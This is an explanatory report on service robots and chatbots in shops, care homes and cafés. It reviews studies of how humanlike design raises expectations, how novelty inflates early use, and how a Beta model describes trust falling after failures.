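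Komatsu and Yamada tested this on 20 Japanese students with a video game. A character walked past 100 sets of three hills, and one hill in each set hid a gold coin. A robot beside the student indicated a hill by barking or beeping one, two or three times, and the student could follow the advice or ignore it. Ten students had AIBO, Sony's robot dog, and ten had a machine built from Lego MindStorms. An experimenter in the next room controlled both robots and made their advice correct 60 percent of the time. Each coin earned the student money towards stationery, with coins in the last 20 sets worth ten times as much as earlier ones, so following bad advice could reduce the student's earnings.

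It made no detectable difference which robot a student had. The researchers then regrouped the students by whether the robot had exceeded or fallen short of their expectations, leaving out one student whose expectations it had met exactly.

| Group | Expected function | Perceived function | Change in liking (maximum score 63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot exceeded expectations (9 students) | 42.6% | 63.4% | +4.9 |
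| Robot fell short (10 students) | 68.7% | 51.0% | −3.4 |

All the robots were right equally often, yet some students liked them more after the game and others less. If the percentages are read as estimates of the success rate, the disappointed students also overcorrected. They began about 9 points too high and ended 9 points too low, whereas the pleasantly surprised students ended within 4 points of the true rate. Disappointment may therefore lead people who trusted a robot too much to trust it too little.

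But this evidence is weak. The researchers formed the two groups after the fact, so something else about the students could explain both the gap and the change in liking. The measures also overlap, because the liking questionnaire included questions about confidence in the robot and whether the student would leave important tasks to it. The experiment is even weaker evidence about Furuta's claim, because neither robot looked human. With only ten students per robot, it could also easily have missed a 20-point difference between the dog's effect on expectations and the Lego machine's.

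### Chatbots with a name and a face

In *Blame the Bot* (2022), Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues tested the claim more directly, using chatbots that were simple by current standards. The real customer chats date from 2016 and 2017, and the experiments used fixed scripts with drop-down menus.

In one experiment, 171 people imagined they were buying a camera and asked the company's chatbot questions. Some used "the Automated Customer Service Center", while others used "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", which had a face and called itself "I". Before the chat, people expected more of Jamie, rating how much it would do for them at 5.50 out of 7, compared with 4.94 for the plain version. Both chatbots followed the same script, and people rated them about equally afterwards, at 3.88 for Jamie and 4.09 for the plain version. The name, face and use of "I" almost doubled the average drop between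 the two ratings, from 0.85 points to 1.62.

The larger gap hurt the company only when customers were angry. Some participants read a version of the story in which customer service had already put them on hold and passed them between people. Their intention to buy the camera was 2.73 out of 7 after talking to Jamie and 3.57 after talking to the plain chatbot. Calm participants experienced the same kind of gap, but it did not significantly affect their intention to buy. The researchers suggest that anger makes people quicker to blame and punish. Their statistics support this only weakly, because the test of whether expectations mattered more for angry people than for calm ones was not significant.

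In another experiment, angry people gave Jamie, the humanlike chatbot, 2.09 stars out of five and the plain chatbot 2.58. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a story meant to cause sadness, people gave Jamie 2.53 stars and the plain chatbot 1.90. A humanlike chatbot seems to suit some unhappy customers but provoke others.

The real chats came from a mobile phone company whose chatbot had a cartoon face, a name and a profile page listing its likes and dislikes. Every customer saw the same chatbot, so the researchers measured anthropomorphism indirectly, by how often customers addressed it by name. Among customers whose messages contained angry words, those who used the name more gave lower ratings. In chats without angry words, using the name made no difference. The result was barely statistically significant, customers had rated only 7.5 percent of the 461,689 chats, and the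 chatbot itself had probably made some of them angry. The experiments are better evidence, although their participants only imagined being customers of a camera company.

Crolic and colleagues advise companies to detect anger early and give angry customers a less humanlike chatbot. That would have been difficult with Pepper, whose face is part of the hardware. The systems in inovex's tests also had the most trouble identifying anger and sadness, the two moods for which the advice differs.

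### Why operators still choose humanlike machines

People who see a machine as humanlike are generally more willing to use it, according to a meta-analysis by Blut and colleagues. It pooled earlier studies covering 11,053 people in 108 samples, who dealt with physical robots, chatbots and other automated services. Those studies had disagreed about whether a humanlike machine attracted users, put them off or made no difference. In *Should service robots look like us*, a Durham University summary for managers, the team describes the overall effects on several marketing outcomes as strong and positive.

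This is compatible with what Crolic and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. The main outcome in the meta-analysis is the intention to use a robot, which a customer can form before interacting with it. *Blame the Bot* measured what people thought after a chatbot had failed to solve their problem. Blut and colleagues also find that perceived intelligence and usefulness are important reasons why people want to use robots they see as humanlike, while rapport matters less. A customer who takes Pepper's face as a sign of intelligence is more likely to walk up to it, but is also more disappointed when it doesn't understand the question, and leaves with a lower opinion of it.

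The positive result has two limits. Blut and colleagues define anthropomorphism by how human a robot seems to the customer, whatever the designer intended. Some people may call a robot humanlike because they already like it, so giving it a more human face would not necessarily win over anyone else. The effect also depends on the kind of service and on the robot's apparent gender. In one earlier study they cite, people preferred humanlike robots for social roles but machinelike ones for work such as assisting in a laboratory. In another meta-analysis, by Roesler and two colleagues, the evidence that humanlike design helps comes mainly from robots meant as social partners and does not carry over to every other field, according to a press release published by the German science news service idw.

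Newer research suggests that customer service may not need humanlike machines at all. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) pooled 327 studies comparing human staff with robots, chatbots or algorithms. Customers were somewhat sceptical of the machines but chose them, or bought from them, about as readily as from people. Seeming machinelike helped all three types of machine, since customers can value speed and consistency for their own sake, while seeming humanlike clearly helped only one and could be irrelevant or even harmful for the others. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, 2026) also disputes the assumption that customers prefer people simply because machines aren't humanlike. The kind of risk a task carries matters too. Social risk made people's view of machines much worse, but they considered machines no less competent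 than people for psychologically risky tasks.

A humanlike robot is therefore a reasonable choice where the operator wants people to approach it and their questions are simple. It is likely to backfire at a complaints desk, where customers often arrive angry and the robot may not be able to help.

### Whether greater ability closes the gap

One of the experiments in *Blame the Bot* suggests that a machine can meet the expectations its human appearance raises. All 365 participants read the story meant to make them angry. When the chatbot left their questions open, participants rated the company 4.28 out of 7 if they met Jamie with a name and picture, 4.69 if Jamie had only a name, and 5.06 if they met the plain version. When the chatbot answered both questions fully, the three versions did equally well. Crolic and colleagues thought that conversational AI might one day be good enough for the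 problem to disappear, though they didn't expect this soon. Language models have since made fluent conversation common, which removes many of the failures that Pepper's scripts caused.

A shop robot has to do more than talk. *Leveraging Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Atuhurra, 2024) divides the language side of a typical social robot into four parts: recognising speech, working out what the user wants, managing the dialogue and producing a voice. Language models can improve this side, and related models that process images can improve the robot's vision, but neither gives it better hands or wheels. A robot with a new language model may therefore talk like a well-informed adult but be unable to pick up a dropped glove.

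Fluent speech may even make customers expect more of the robot's body. A person who can discuss the merits of two brands of coffee can nearly always fetch either from the shelf, so customers who judge the robot as they would a person will expect the same of it. The table uses invented figures for a robot that answers questions and fetches goods to show how this could cancel much of the benefit. Each pair gives the number of successes customers expect in 100 attempts, followed by the number the robot achieves.

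| Robot | Answering questions | Fetching goods | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted speech | 70 expected, 40 achieved | 50 expected, 20 achieved | 30 |
| Language model | 90 expected, 90 achieved | 70 expected, 20 achieved | 25 |

The language model closes the gap for questions. But because the robot sounds cleverer, customers now expect 70 successful fetches instead of 50, so the average gap shrinks by only 5 points. If they had come to expect more than 80, the average gap would have grown. How strong this effect is in practice is an open question. The 15 people who tried Chen and colleagues' language-model Pepper were happy with it, but they were rating a conversation, not physical tasks like fetching.

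The newest shop robots do have working hands. On 2 and 3 November 2026, the Chinese manufacturer AgiBot livestreamed six of its G2 humanoids working for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience store. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) reports that they completed 1,730 tasks, including 683 greetings, 369 retrievals or deliveries of goods and 147 coffees. People also tested them by asking for sugar-free Coke instead of regular, putting obstacles in their way and shaking a container while a robot was trying to take food from it.

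The robots in the trial made coffee, which Pepper could not have done, but 39 percent of their 1,730 completed tasks were greetings, which are hard to get wrong. Each robot completed about 12 tasks an hour. Without the number of attempts, there is no success rate to compare with what customers expected. TechSpot notes that the report of the trial does not specify whether the robots needed human help, charging breaks or maintenance.

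Four of the six robots passed the final assessment. The cleaning robot failed because it came across a full rubbish bin during the night, left its route and ended up outside the store. The robot that patrolled the shelves could not keep up with the pace of sales and, according to the assessment, lacked initiative in checking and restocking goods. People don't usually criticise machines such as vending machines for lacking initiative, so even AgiBot's trial judged one of its robots partly by the standard for a human employee. *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment* (2025), a study of how robots can recover from failures, gives a proactive and autonomous assistant as an example of what users may expect a robot to be.

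*A New Store in Hong Kong Has No Human Employees* (Landymore, June 2026) describes a waterfront pop-up store where a single humanoid robot from the Beijing company Galbot stocks shelves, fetches goods and handles checkout. The company says the robot can start friendly conversations in several languages, and it sells over-the-counter medicines as well as snacks. A customer who has just had a pleasant chat with it may well ask which painkiller is safe to take with another drug. If the answer is wrong, no staff are there to correct it, and the customer may not notice. High expectations are most likely to produce misplaced trust instead of disappointment in situations like this.

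CP AI Robotics, which operates mainly in Thailand, plans a more cautious use of its C1 robot in Japanese convenience stores from as early as 2027. The C1 speaks more than 20 languages and uses facial expressions and gestures, but its makers told an industry event in Tokyo in October that they want it to work alongside people and are not aiming for unstaffed stores, according to News On Japan's *Humanoid Robots Set to Enter Japanese Convenience Stores*. Customers who expect too much of the robot can then at least ask a nearby employee.

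Takanori Komatsu, the cognitive scientist who proposed the adaptation gap, doubts that robots' limited ability is the main obstacle to their use in everyday life. "It's not a matter of technology," he says in Scientific American's *Friend or fridge*, and he suggests that people may be unconsciously uneasy about robots. If he is right, some people will avoid a robot however well it performs.

### Designing for low expectations

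Designers can also reduce disappointment by giving a robot a shape that leads users to expect less. Furuta said that if Pepper was meant as entertainment, it should have looked like a dog or a stuffed animal. Some companies have taken this approach. Lovot, a round, pet-like robot from a start-up led by a former SoftBank Robotics executive, is meant to cheer people up but not to help them with work. Panasonic went further with Nicobo, introduced in 2021, which it designed as a vulnerable creature that makes its owner want to look after it. Nicobo can also make flatulence sounds.

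Matsumoto and colleagues proposed a less extreme version of the idea before either product existed. Komatsu and Yamada describe it as a "minimal design policy", under which designers use as few human features as possible so that users neither overestimate nor underestimate a machine. Matsumoto's team applied the policy to a robot called Muu.

These designs work partly because they give the robot an easier job. Nobody expects Nicobo to handle a return at a shoe shop, for example. An operator that wants a receptionist can't simplify the job in the same way, because the job itself raises expectations. The Henn na Hotel's velociraptor didn't look human, but it stood at a front desk, where guests expect someone who can tell them how to get to the airport. Based on their experiment, Komatsu and Yamada similarly advised designers to consider a machine's task and its relationship with the user as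 well as its appearance.

Operators can try to lower expectations with a warning, which costs less than redesigning the machine. In the last experiment in *Blame the Bot*, some of the 302 participants read beforehand that the chatbot would do its best but was "just a bot", and that they shouldn't get their hopes too high. Without the warning, angry participants rated the company 3.90 out of 7 after using Jamie, the humanlike chatbot, and 4.63 after using the plain one. With the warning, the ratings were 4.32 and 4.25, and the difference was no longer significant. The warning raised the rating for Jamie, but the rating for the plain chatbot was lower with the warning than without it, so a warning may not help an operator whose machine already looks like a machine.

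Low expectations also have a drawback that Komatsu and Yamada's game could not show. Their students sat beside the robot for 100 rounds, long enough for the sceptics to be pleasantly surprised, but a shopper who expects nothing from a robot walks past it and never learns that it could have helped. Even people who stop to talk may keep their low opinion. Shusuke Komatsu and colleagues compared visitors' views of a talking robot at the Osaka-Kansai Expo before and after they spoke with it. Visitors who thought well of it at the start rated it highly however much they talked. Among those who started with a low opinion, the ones who talked a lot gave significantly lower ratings.

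## How novelty raises early use and then fades

Some people walk up to a robot only to see what it does, and their curiosity can make its first few weeks busy. The novelty effect is this extra interest and use, which comes from a thing being new and fades with exposure. The Ittokai care home reported that residents lost interest sooner than expected, which fits this pattern, but it published no counts of how often they joined in.

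### The curve of use

To see the effect in figures, an operator has to count newcomers separately from people who come back:

uses in a week = first-time users + returning users

Suppose 400 people regularly pass through a building with a robot in the lobby. Each week, 30 percent of those who have not yet tried the robot try it. The table uses these invented figures to compare two robots. In any given week, 5 percent of past users return to the first and 40 percent return to the second.

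| Week | First-time users | Total uses if 5% go back | Total uses if 40% go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 84 | 90 | 132 |
| 4 | 41 | 54 | 146 |
| 12 | 2 | 22 | 159 |

Both robots would score the same in a one-week pilot, although one will settle at about 20 uses a week and the other at about 160. First-time use of both robots falls simply because fewer people in the building are left to try them. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, a 2026 study of a navigation robot for blind people, gives a similar reason why short trials may misrepresent long-term adoption.

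New people arrive at an airport or a world's fair every day, so a robot there may never run out of first-time users. It could look popular for years even if hardly anyone would use it twice.

### Boredom and disappointment

Customers may stop using a robot because its novelty has worn off or because it failed them, for instance by not delivering their coffee. Suppose 100 people try a robot that fails half of them, and ten come back. If failures make no difference to who returns, about five of the ten will be people the robot served properly and five will be people it failed. If failures drive people away, all ten may be people it served properly. The operator sees ten returning customers in both cases, and can distinguish the cases only by knowing how each person's first visit went.

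Even a controlled experiment may not establish why people respond less to a robot over time. In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025), a robot tried to get people to stand up and move during a break. In the second session, fewer stood up immediately and fewer stayed active for the whole break. The paper suggests that their curiosity had faded, perhaps because they had realised the robot would not react to what they did. It also suggests that they no longer felt they had to be polite to it.

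### The robot barista in Stockton

*Faulty Coffees* (Wilson, Robb and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-week trial of a robot barista in the bistro of an over-50s housing complex in Stockton, England. The robot consisted of a Furhat talking head and a high-end coffee machine. Residents named it Basil, after the hotel manager in *Fawlty Towers*. Participants scanned a loyalty card and could have one free coffee a day. To test whether stories would keep people coming back, the team had Basil tell some participants about the local area and the day's activities in story form and give others the plain facts.

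Too few participants came back for the study to answer the question. Basil served 44 coffees to 32 participants over five weeks. One person had four coffees, two had three, five had two and 23 had one. These figures add up to only 43 coffees and 31 people. One more person who had a single coffee would explain both gaps, but the paper does not mention the discrepancy. Either way, about three-quarters of the participants used the free daily service only once.

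The bistro staff thought curiosity explained much of this. One called Basil a "shiny new toy in the corner" and said that by the end the residents had "seen it, done it, got the t-shirt". Staff also doubted that people would have tried it if a coffee had cost a pound. But a staff member who had used Basil a couple of times said they had stopped because making a coffee by hand was quicker.

Basil also failed often. The instructions for switching it on in the morning left out a step. In the second week the coffee machine broke down and stayed out of use until someone from the research team repaired it. At lunchtime residents could hardly hear Basil, staff thought it struggled to hear them, and some gave up and left. One resident tried it once, could not make it understand and got no coffee. Another took the cup away too early. One participant complained that the coffee was lukewarm.

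The feedback forms were also on a tablet with small text, and many residents were not used to touch screens, so staff had to help. The team had hoped to free staff time, but Basil took up more of it.

Any of these problems could have kept people away, and the long breakdown came in the second week, when fading curiosity might also have begun to show. Some participants rarely drank coffee, and one preferred talking to a human. The team did not have a more reliable robot to compare Basil with, and the paper gives no weekly counts. The number of return visits is uncertain because residents shared and lost their cards, so two people could be counted as one regular, and someone who replaced a lost card could be counted as two people who each came once. The team interviewed only five participants and two staff at the end.

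Wilson and colleagues suggest that curiosity and failure may reinforce each other. In an earlier trial, some users adapted to the robot's weaknesses by speaking louder or moving. Someone who only wants to try the robot has little reason to make that effort, so a single failure may stop them from ever using it again.

### A wine adviser in a supermarket

Merle Reimann and colleagues (2023) found signs that novelty affected who used a Pepper robot they placed beside the wine shelf of a small Amsterdam supermarket for three weeks. Customers told it what kind of wine they wanted and how much they wanted to spend, and it showed them three bottles on its screen. *Waarom hebben sociale robots in de supermarkt (nog) geen succes als wijnadviseur?*, the team's Dutch summary (Hindriks, van de Sanden and colleagues, 2024), reports that of 1,396 customers observed, 582 stopped without using the robot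 and 265 used it.

Only 44 of those 265 users bought wine. Of the 222 customers who bought wine, 20 percent used the robot, compared with 19 percent of those who bought none. Wanting wine apparently made almost no difference to whether people consulted a wine adviser, which is good evidence that most users were just curious. Some of the 221 users who left without wine may have come for advice and disliked all three suggestions, but this is unlikely to account for most of them.

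Hindriks and colleagues also think curiosity drove most of the use. They point out that the shop had a limited range, that most wine buyers already knew which bottle they wanted, and that people often choose wine by personal taste. They add that in their other projects, customers responded better to robots' advice on practical goods such as potting soil. These are good reasons for wine buyers to ignore the robot, but they don't explain why so many other people used it.

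The 131 users who filled in a questionnaire rated the robot 3.94 out of 5 for trustworthiness and 3.77 for usefulness. The trust score means little because most users bought no wine, so they risked nothing by believing the robot's advice. The questionnaires alone might have misled an operator into ordering more robots.

Three weeks in one shop can show that customers are curious about a robot, but the summary has no weekly figures to show whether that curiosity faded. Small software faults in the first week would also make weekly totals harder to interpret, because if the robot worked better later, the improvement could partly hide a fall in interest.

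### When people come back

Studies of two other coffee robots give a better idea of repeat use. *RoboCafé in the Open* (Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm in a university building that made coffee and chatted using a language model. *Feeding the Coffee Habit* (Lim, Robb and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the Stockton barista, which ran in a common room for staff and postgraduates at Heriot-Watt University.

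| Robot | Period | People | Uses | Uses per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockton (Wilson and colleagues) | 5 weeks | 32 | 44 | 1.4 |
| RoboCafé (Pineda and colleagues) | 12 days over 3 weeks | 108 | 148 | 1.4 |
| Common room (Lim and colleagues) | 6 weeks | 53 signed up | 186 | 3.5 |

The same average can result from very different habits. In Stockton nobody had more than four coffees. At RoboCafé, 93 people ordered once and did not return. The other 15 made 40 return visits between them, 22 of which came from three customers, so a small group had made the robot part of their routine.

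RoboCafé's returning customers also talked to it less, and they seem to have lost interest in the conversation sooner than in the coffee. The robot typically responded to six remarks on a first visit, but on half of the return visits it responded to none. One customer turned off the robot's speaker after ordering.

However, the software changed during the study. The chatty version ran only in the first two weeks. Throughout the third week, the robot ran a terse version that answered small talk only when someone clearly addressed it. Return visits tend to come late, so the terse version may explain part of the drop. The robot also recognised returning customers on only 16 of the 40 return visits, mainly because people typed a new or misspelt email address. It therefore treated many regulars as new customers, which would not have encouraged them to chat.

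The common room provides the strongest evidence of lasting use. Of the 21 people who answered the final questionnaire, 15 said they would go on using the robot. Those who had lost interest were probably less likely to answer, but even if everyone else who signed up would have said no, the 15 are 28 percent of the original 53. Eighteen of the 21 called the robot a tool, and only two referred to it by its name, Alex. Free coffee was part of the appeal, since about a quarter mentioned it. Lim and colleagues don't give weekly counts, so the 186 uses could include a large early peak.

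Use seems to last longer when a robot meets a recurring need. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) presents one family's usage record as fairly representative. The family used its robot less as the novelty wore off, but use of the core activities fell less than use of extras such as jokes and dances.

A pilot can also understate how much people will eventually like a robot. *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* followed 70 home robots for up to six months and found that users' opinions fell at first but later rose. The study links the rise to the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. A trial that ended during the dip would have missed the recovery. Better opinions don't necessarily mean more use, though, because people can grow fond of a robot they seldom switch on.

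### Whether anthropomorphism fades

The three-factor theory holds that people anthropomorphize a machine partly because they want to predict what it will do. If so, they should anthropomorphize it less once they can predict it. *The Dynamics of Anthropomorphism in Robotics* (Lemaignan, Fink and Dillenbourg, 2014) presents a model based on this idea.

In their model, anthropomorphism peaks within seconds or hours of the first meeting. It falls over the next few days as the person learns to predict the robot and begins to treat it as a tool, then settles at a stable level, which may be zero. Unexpected behaviour can raise it again for a while. If a robot that always takes the same route suddenly takes another, an observer may assume it had a reason. But an observer who thinks the change is a fault may see the robot as less human.

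*The Cognitive Correlates of Anthropomorphism*, a companion paper by Lemaignan, Fink and colleagues, adds that how much people anthropomorphize a robot at first is generally not correlated with how much they do so in the long term. People can become disappointed with a humanoid robot and end up treating it as an appliance, while some soldiers reportedly named their PackBot, a military robot that does not look human, and wanted it repaired instead of replaced. If this is right, Pepper's face could attract people on the first day without affecting how they saw it a month later.

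The model is only a sketch, based on a literature review, a field study of robot vacuum cleaners in homes and two unfinished experiments with children. Its curve has no data points.

Research on voice assistants in homes partly supports this pattern. In *Once a kind friend is now a thing*, Cho, Lee and Lee (2019) followed eight households with an Amazon Echo smart speaker for 12 weeks. They used diaries, surveys and interviews with first-time users to describe how such devices lose their presence in the home. Eight households are enough to show that this can happen, but not how common it is.

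More recent studies that measured people's views repeatedly have had mixed results. In *Likable or Intelligent?* (2025), people spent eight weeks with either a Pepper or a virtual agent called Charlotte. Ratings of how humanlike each seemed fell slightly over that time, but the change was not statistically significant. *From Canada to Japan* (2025) had people operate robots remotely to pick up and place objects. Their ratings of the robots' warmth fell over repeated sessions, while ratings of competence did not change significantly. The paper suggests that warmth ratings probably fell because the plain task gave the robots no chance to be sociable.

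Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, found that ratings of a plain chatbot dipped and then partly recovered, relative to ratings of users' own AI companions. They asked 110 people who already used AI companions to chat with the plain chatbot once a week. It scored 0.13 points lower than their companions on anthropomorphism in the first week and 0.67 lower in the second, but the gap narrowed to 0.35 in the third week and 0.27 in the fourth. The early drop fits the 2014 model, but the recovery does not. However, about a quarter of the participants dropped out, and if they were the least impressed, their departure would have raised the later averages. People who already had an AI companion may also be unusually ready to see a chatbot as human.

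Together, these studies make an early decline plausible, but they don't show that anthropomorphism usually disappears. They also provide little evidence about the peak in the 2014 model, which comes within hours. Researchers who compare the first week with the eighth could miss it.

### Separating the causes

Researchers could distinguish boredom from disappointment by running a reliable robot and an unreliable one over the same weeks. The two would look the same, follow the same script and serve the same coffee, but one would fail on, say, a third of its orders. Researchers would assign people to a robot at random and keep the groups apart so that neither heard about the other's experience.

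Suppose a reliable robot and an unreliable one each get 100 uses in the first week, and by the sixth week the reliable robot gets 60 and the unreliable one gets 25. Breakdowns can't explain the 40 uses that the reliable robot lost. The unreliable robot lost 35 more than that because of its failures.

The loss of 40 could have causes other than novelty, such as perhaps people wanting less coffee as the weather got warmer. A third group with an ordinary self-service machine would help to check this. If use of that machine stayed level, demand for coffee had probably not changed, and fading curiosity would better explain the reliable robot's losses.

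The researchers could also test whether curious visitors are less forgiving, as Wilson and colleagues suspect. They would let another group use a reliable robot for several months, then introduce the same rate of failure. If these experienced users were more likely to come back after a failure than newcomers, that would support the suspicion.

Such an experiment would need far more people than Stockton had. If 25 percent of the reliable robot's users came back but only 10 percent of the unreliable robot's users did, the researchers would need about 100 people per robot for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would also need a better way to recognise returning customers than loyalty cards, which people share, or email addresses, which people mistype.

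Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, offer a useful model for when to measure use. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They surveyed participants four times, then checked four weeks after the study how much people still used the chatbot or the games. The follow-up matters because participants were paid, so their use during the 21 days was not entirely voluntary. A robot barista study could likewise leave the machines running after the questionnaires stop, to see how much people still use them.

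Researchers should also ask people at intervals how many orders in ten they expect the robot to get right. Someone who still expects nine but no longer comes has probably lost interest, while someone whose estimate has dropped to five has probably been disappointed. Answers from people who have stopped coming matter most, so researchers would have to contact them away from the robot.

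## How a failure changes trust

A customer who expects a robot to get nine orders in ten right will expect less of it after it brings her the wrong drink. The size of the drop depends on what she has already seen the robot do and how heavily she weighs a failure relative to a success. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) gives a formula that includes both factors.

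### The Beta model

Most studies ask people once, at the end of an experiment, how much they trust a machine. Guo and Yang's model instead estimates trust after every task. It treats trust as a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, a standard probability distribution for quantities in that range. Two positive numbers, a and b, determine its shape. Here a stands for good experience with the robot and b for bad experience, and the predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

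trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds an amount *s* to *a*, and each failure adds an amount *f* to *b*. The starting values of *a* and *b* describe what the person thinks of the robot before using it. A person is optimistic if *a* starts much larger than *b*, and changes their mind slowly if *a* and *b* are both large.

Take a = 8, b = 2, s = 1 and f = 3. These are invented values for an optimistic customer who counts a failure three times as heavily as a success. Trust starts at 8/10, or 0.80. One failure raises b to 5 and cuts trust to 8/13, or 0.62. The next success only brings it up to 0.64, and the robot needs 12 successes in a row to get back to 0.80. The number needed follows from the values just before the failure:

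successes needed = (a / b) × (f / s)

With the same weights, a customer whose trust was 0.50 before a failure needs to see three successes to return to that level, and one whose trust was 0.90 needs to see 27. High initial trust is therefore harder to restore. If a human face raises customers' expectations, it also lengthens the recovery after the robot's first mistake.

A failure lowers trust less when the customer has already seen the robot succeed many times. If the robot serves the same customer correctly 40 times before it fails, *a* rises to 48 and trust to 0.96, and the failure then lowers trust only to 0.91.

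### How well the model fits

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who controlled four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' pictures for threats. The drones also detected threats automatically, with a reliability of 70, 80 or 90 percent. Each person did 100 trials and rated their trust after every one.

For each participant, the researchers estimated typical values of a, b, s and f from the other 38. They then gave the model that participant's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, and used it to predict the rest. Its typical error (the root mean square error, which penalises large misses) was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. For most people, f was larger than s.

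An error of 7 points in 100 is good, but the test was fairly favorable to the model. The researchers had to simplify the two rival models so that all three used only the drones' record of successes and failures. The regular trust ratings also helped, and when the model received one only every 25 trials, its error rose to 8.5 points. Guo and Yang did not compare the model with the simple guess that trust stays where the person last reported it. Since most participants' trust settled after the early trials, that guess might have done well too.

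The model also doesn't describe everyone. Some participants' trust rose and fell in ways the drones' performance did not explain, and four people reported very low trust almost throughout. Better performance may do little to win over such people. The model also assumes that the machine's reliability never changes, that every task either succeeds or fails, and that the person learns the result immediately. The last assumption often fails in a shop, where a customer may not notice a wrong answer.

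### Where trust settles

Suppose a robot succeeds with probability r, its reliability. After many uses, the starting values of a and b hardly matter, because a has grown in proportion to r × s and b in proportion to (1 − r) × f. Trust then approaches a fixed level:

long-run trust = rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

If people weigh successes and failures equally, their trust settles at exactly r, so experience alone calibrates it. If they weigh failures more heavily, their trust settles too low.

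| Reliability | Long-run trust if f = s | If f = 2s | If f = 3s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The first row is close to what a real service robot achieved recently. In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (Terashima, Yano and colleagues, 2026), a robot took orders and served customers in a mock restaurant. It delivered the right items 21 times out of 38, or 55 percent, and failed mainly because it misheard the order or mistook one object for another. A regular customer with the weights in the example would end up trusting it at about 0.29. I calculated this figure because the researchers did not track anyone's trust over repeated orders.

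A customer might know that the robot gets 55 orders in 100 right and still give it a trust rating of 0.29, because a wrong order causes more trouble than a right one saves. Guo and Yang's participants rated their trust separately from how reliable they thought the drones were. A rating of 0.29 is undertrust if it is an estimate of the robot's accuracy, but it could be sensible as a judgement about whether to order from the robot.

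### Customers who leave

The formula for long-run trust assumes that people keep using the robot. Drone operators in an experiment have to, but a customer can leave after a failure and never see the robot's later successes. The Stockton resident who got no coffee from the robot barista, for example, tried it only once. An early failure can therefore permanently damage a customer's trust, even if the robot works well afterwards.

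Suppose the customer in the example stops using the robot once her trust falls below 0.65. A failure on her first visit lowers it to 0.62, and a failure on her second, after one success, lowers it to 0.64, so she leaves in either case. If the first two visits go well, a failure on the third lowers her trust only to 0.67, and she stays. A robot that is right 90 percent of the time would lose 19 percent of such customers within two visits, and one that is right 55 percent of the time would lose about 70 percent.

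An operator who surveys only current users would miss the customers who stopped using the robot, and so would overestimate average trust. Undertrust also lasts longer than overtrust, because customers who trust the robot too little stop using it and can't find out that they misjudged it.

### Which failures cost most

The Beta model gives every failure the same weight, but people seem to mind some failures more than others. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people videos of a robot arm whose task was to put a plastic water bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants bet two dollars of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers counted confidence in the robot as positive and in the coin as negative, giving a score from −5 to +5.

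The first video showed one of five failures, one of those failures followed by a success, or only a success. The table gives the average change in score after that video.

| What the robot did | Change if it stopped there | Change if it then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
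| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Made no mistake | – | +1.31 |

Trust fell most when the robot fumbled or froze, and least when it smoothly did the wrong thing. However, each average comes from only about 30 people, and the differences among the five failures narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. The result for the flask is also ambiguous, because 42 percent of participants thought the robot had done its job. Violette and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which clumsy execution and wrong plans damaged trust equally.

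If the pattern is real, it is a problem for shops, because customers may forgive a robot that fluently sends them to the wrong floor more easily than one that freezes, even when the wrong directions waste more of their time. Ittokai's Peppers stopped in the middle of a shift, a failure people can't overlook. Wrong directions given fluently are more like the robot arm's mistake with the stapler, and one participant took that video as proof that the robot was capable. But the experiment only tested how people judge a robot arm, and nobody in it had to act on a wrong answer.

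Trust recovered much faster than in the worked example. After two more videos, both showing successes, 95 percent of participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3, and the average score in every group was above its starting point. Under the Beta formula, two successes are enough only if (a / b) × (f / s) is 2 or less. A value that low is plausible for people who began with just a photograph and a description of the task, and so had little trust to lose. They were also paid to watch the videos, so they saw the successes that a disappointed customer would miss. Even so, those who had seen an uncorrected failure scored lower at the end than the others (3.88 compared with 4.58).

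*How the Timing and Magnitude of Robot Errors Influence Peoples' Trust* (2017) reports that larger errors went with larger losses of trust. Participants in the experiment saw a robot make errors among four correct actions, then faced a simulated emergency that tested their trust in it.

The reason for a failure also affects how trust recovers. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) found that when a partner explained a failure as an error, people regained trust in the partner's ability, goodwill and honesty. When the partner explained it as a choice, they regained trust only in its ability. The results were the same for human and robot partners. A shop robot that recommends the wrong wine because it misheard the customer might therefore be easier to forgive than one that recommends an expensive bottle because the shop wants to sell it.

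### Early and late failures

In the Beta model, the order of events does not affect the final level of trust. With the values in the example, 40 successes and one failure lead to 0.91 whether the failure comes first or last. But if the failure comes first, trust drops to 0.62 and takes 12 successes to recover, and the customer may leave before then. If it comes last, trust never falls below 0.80.

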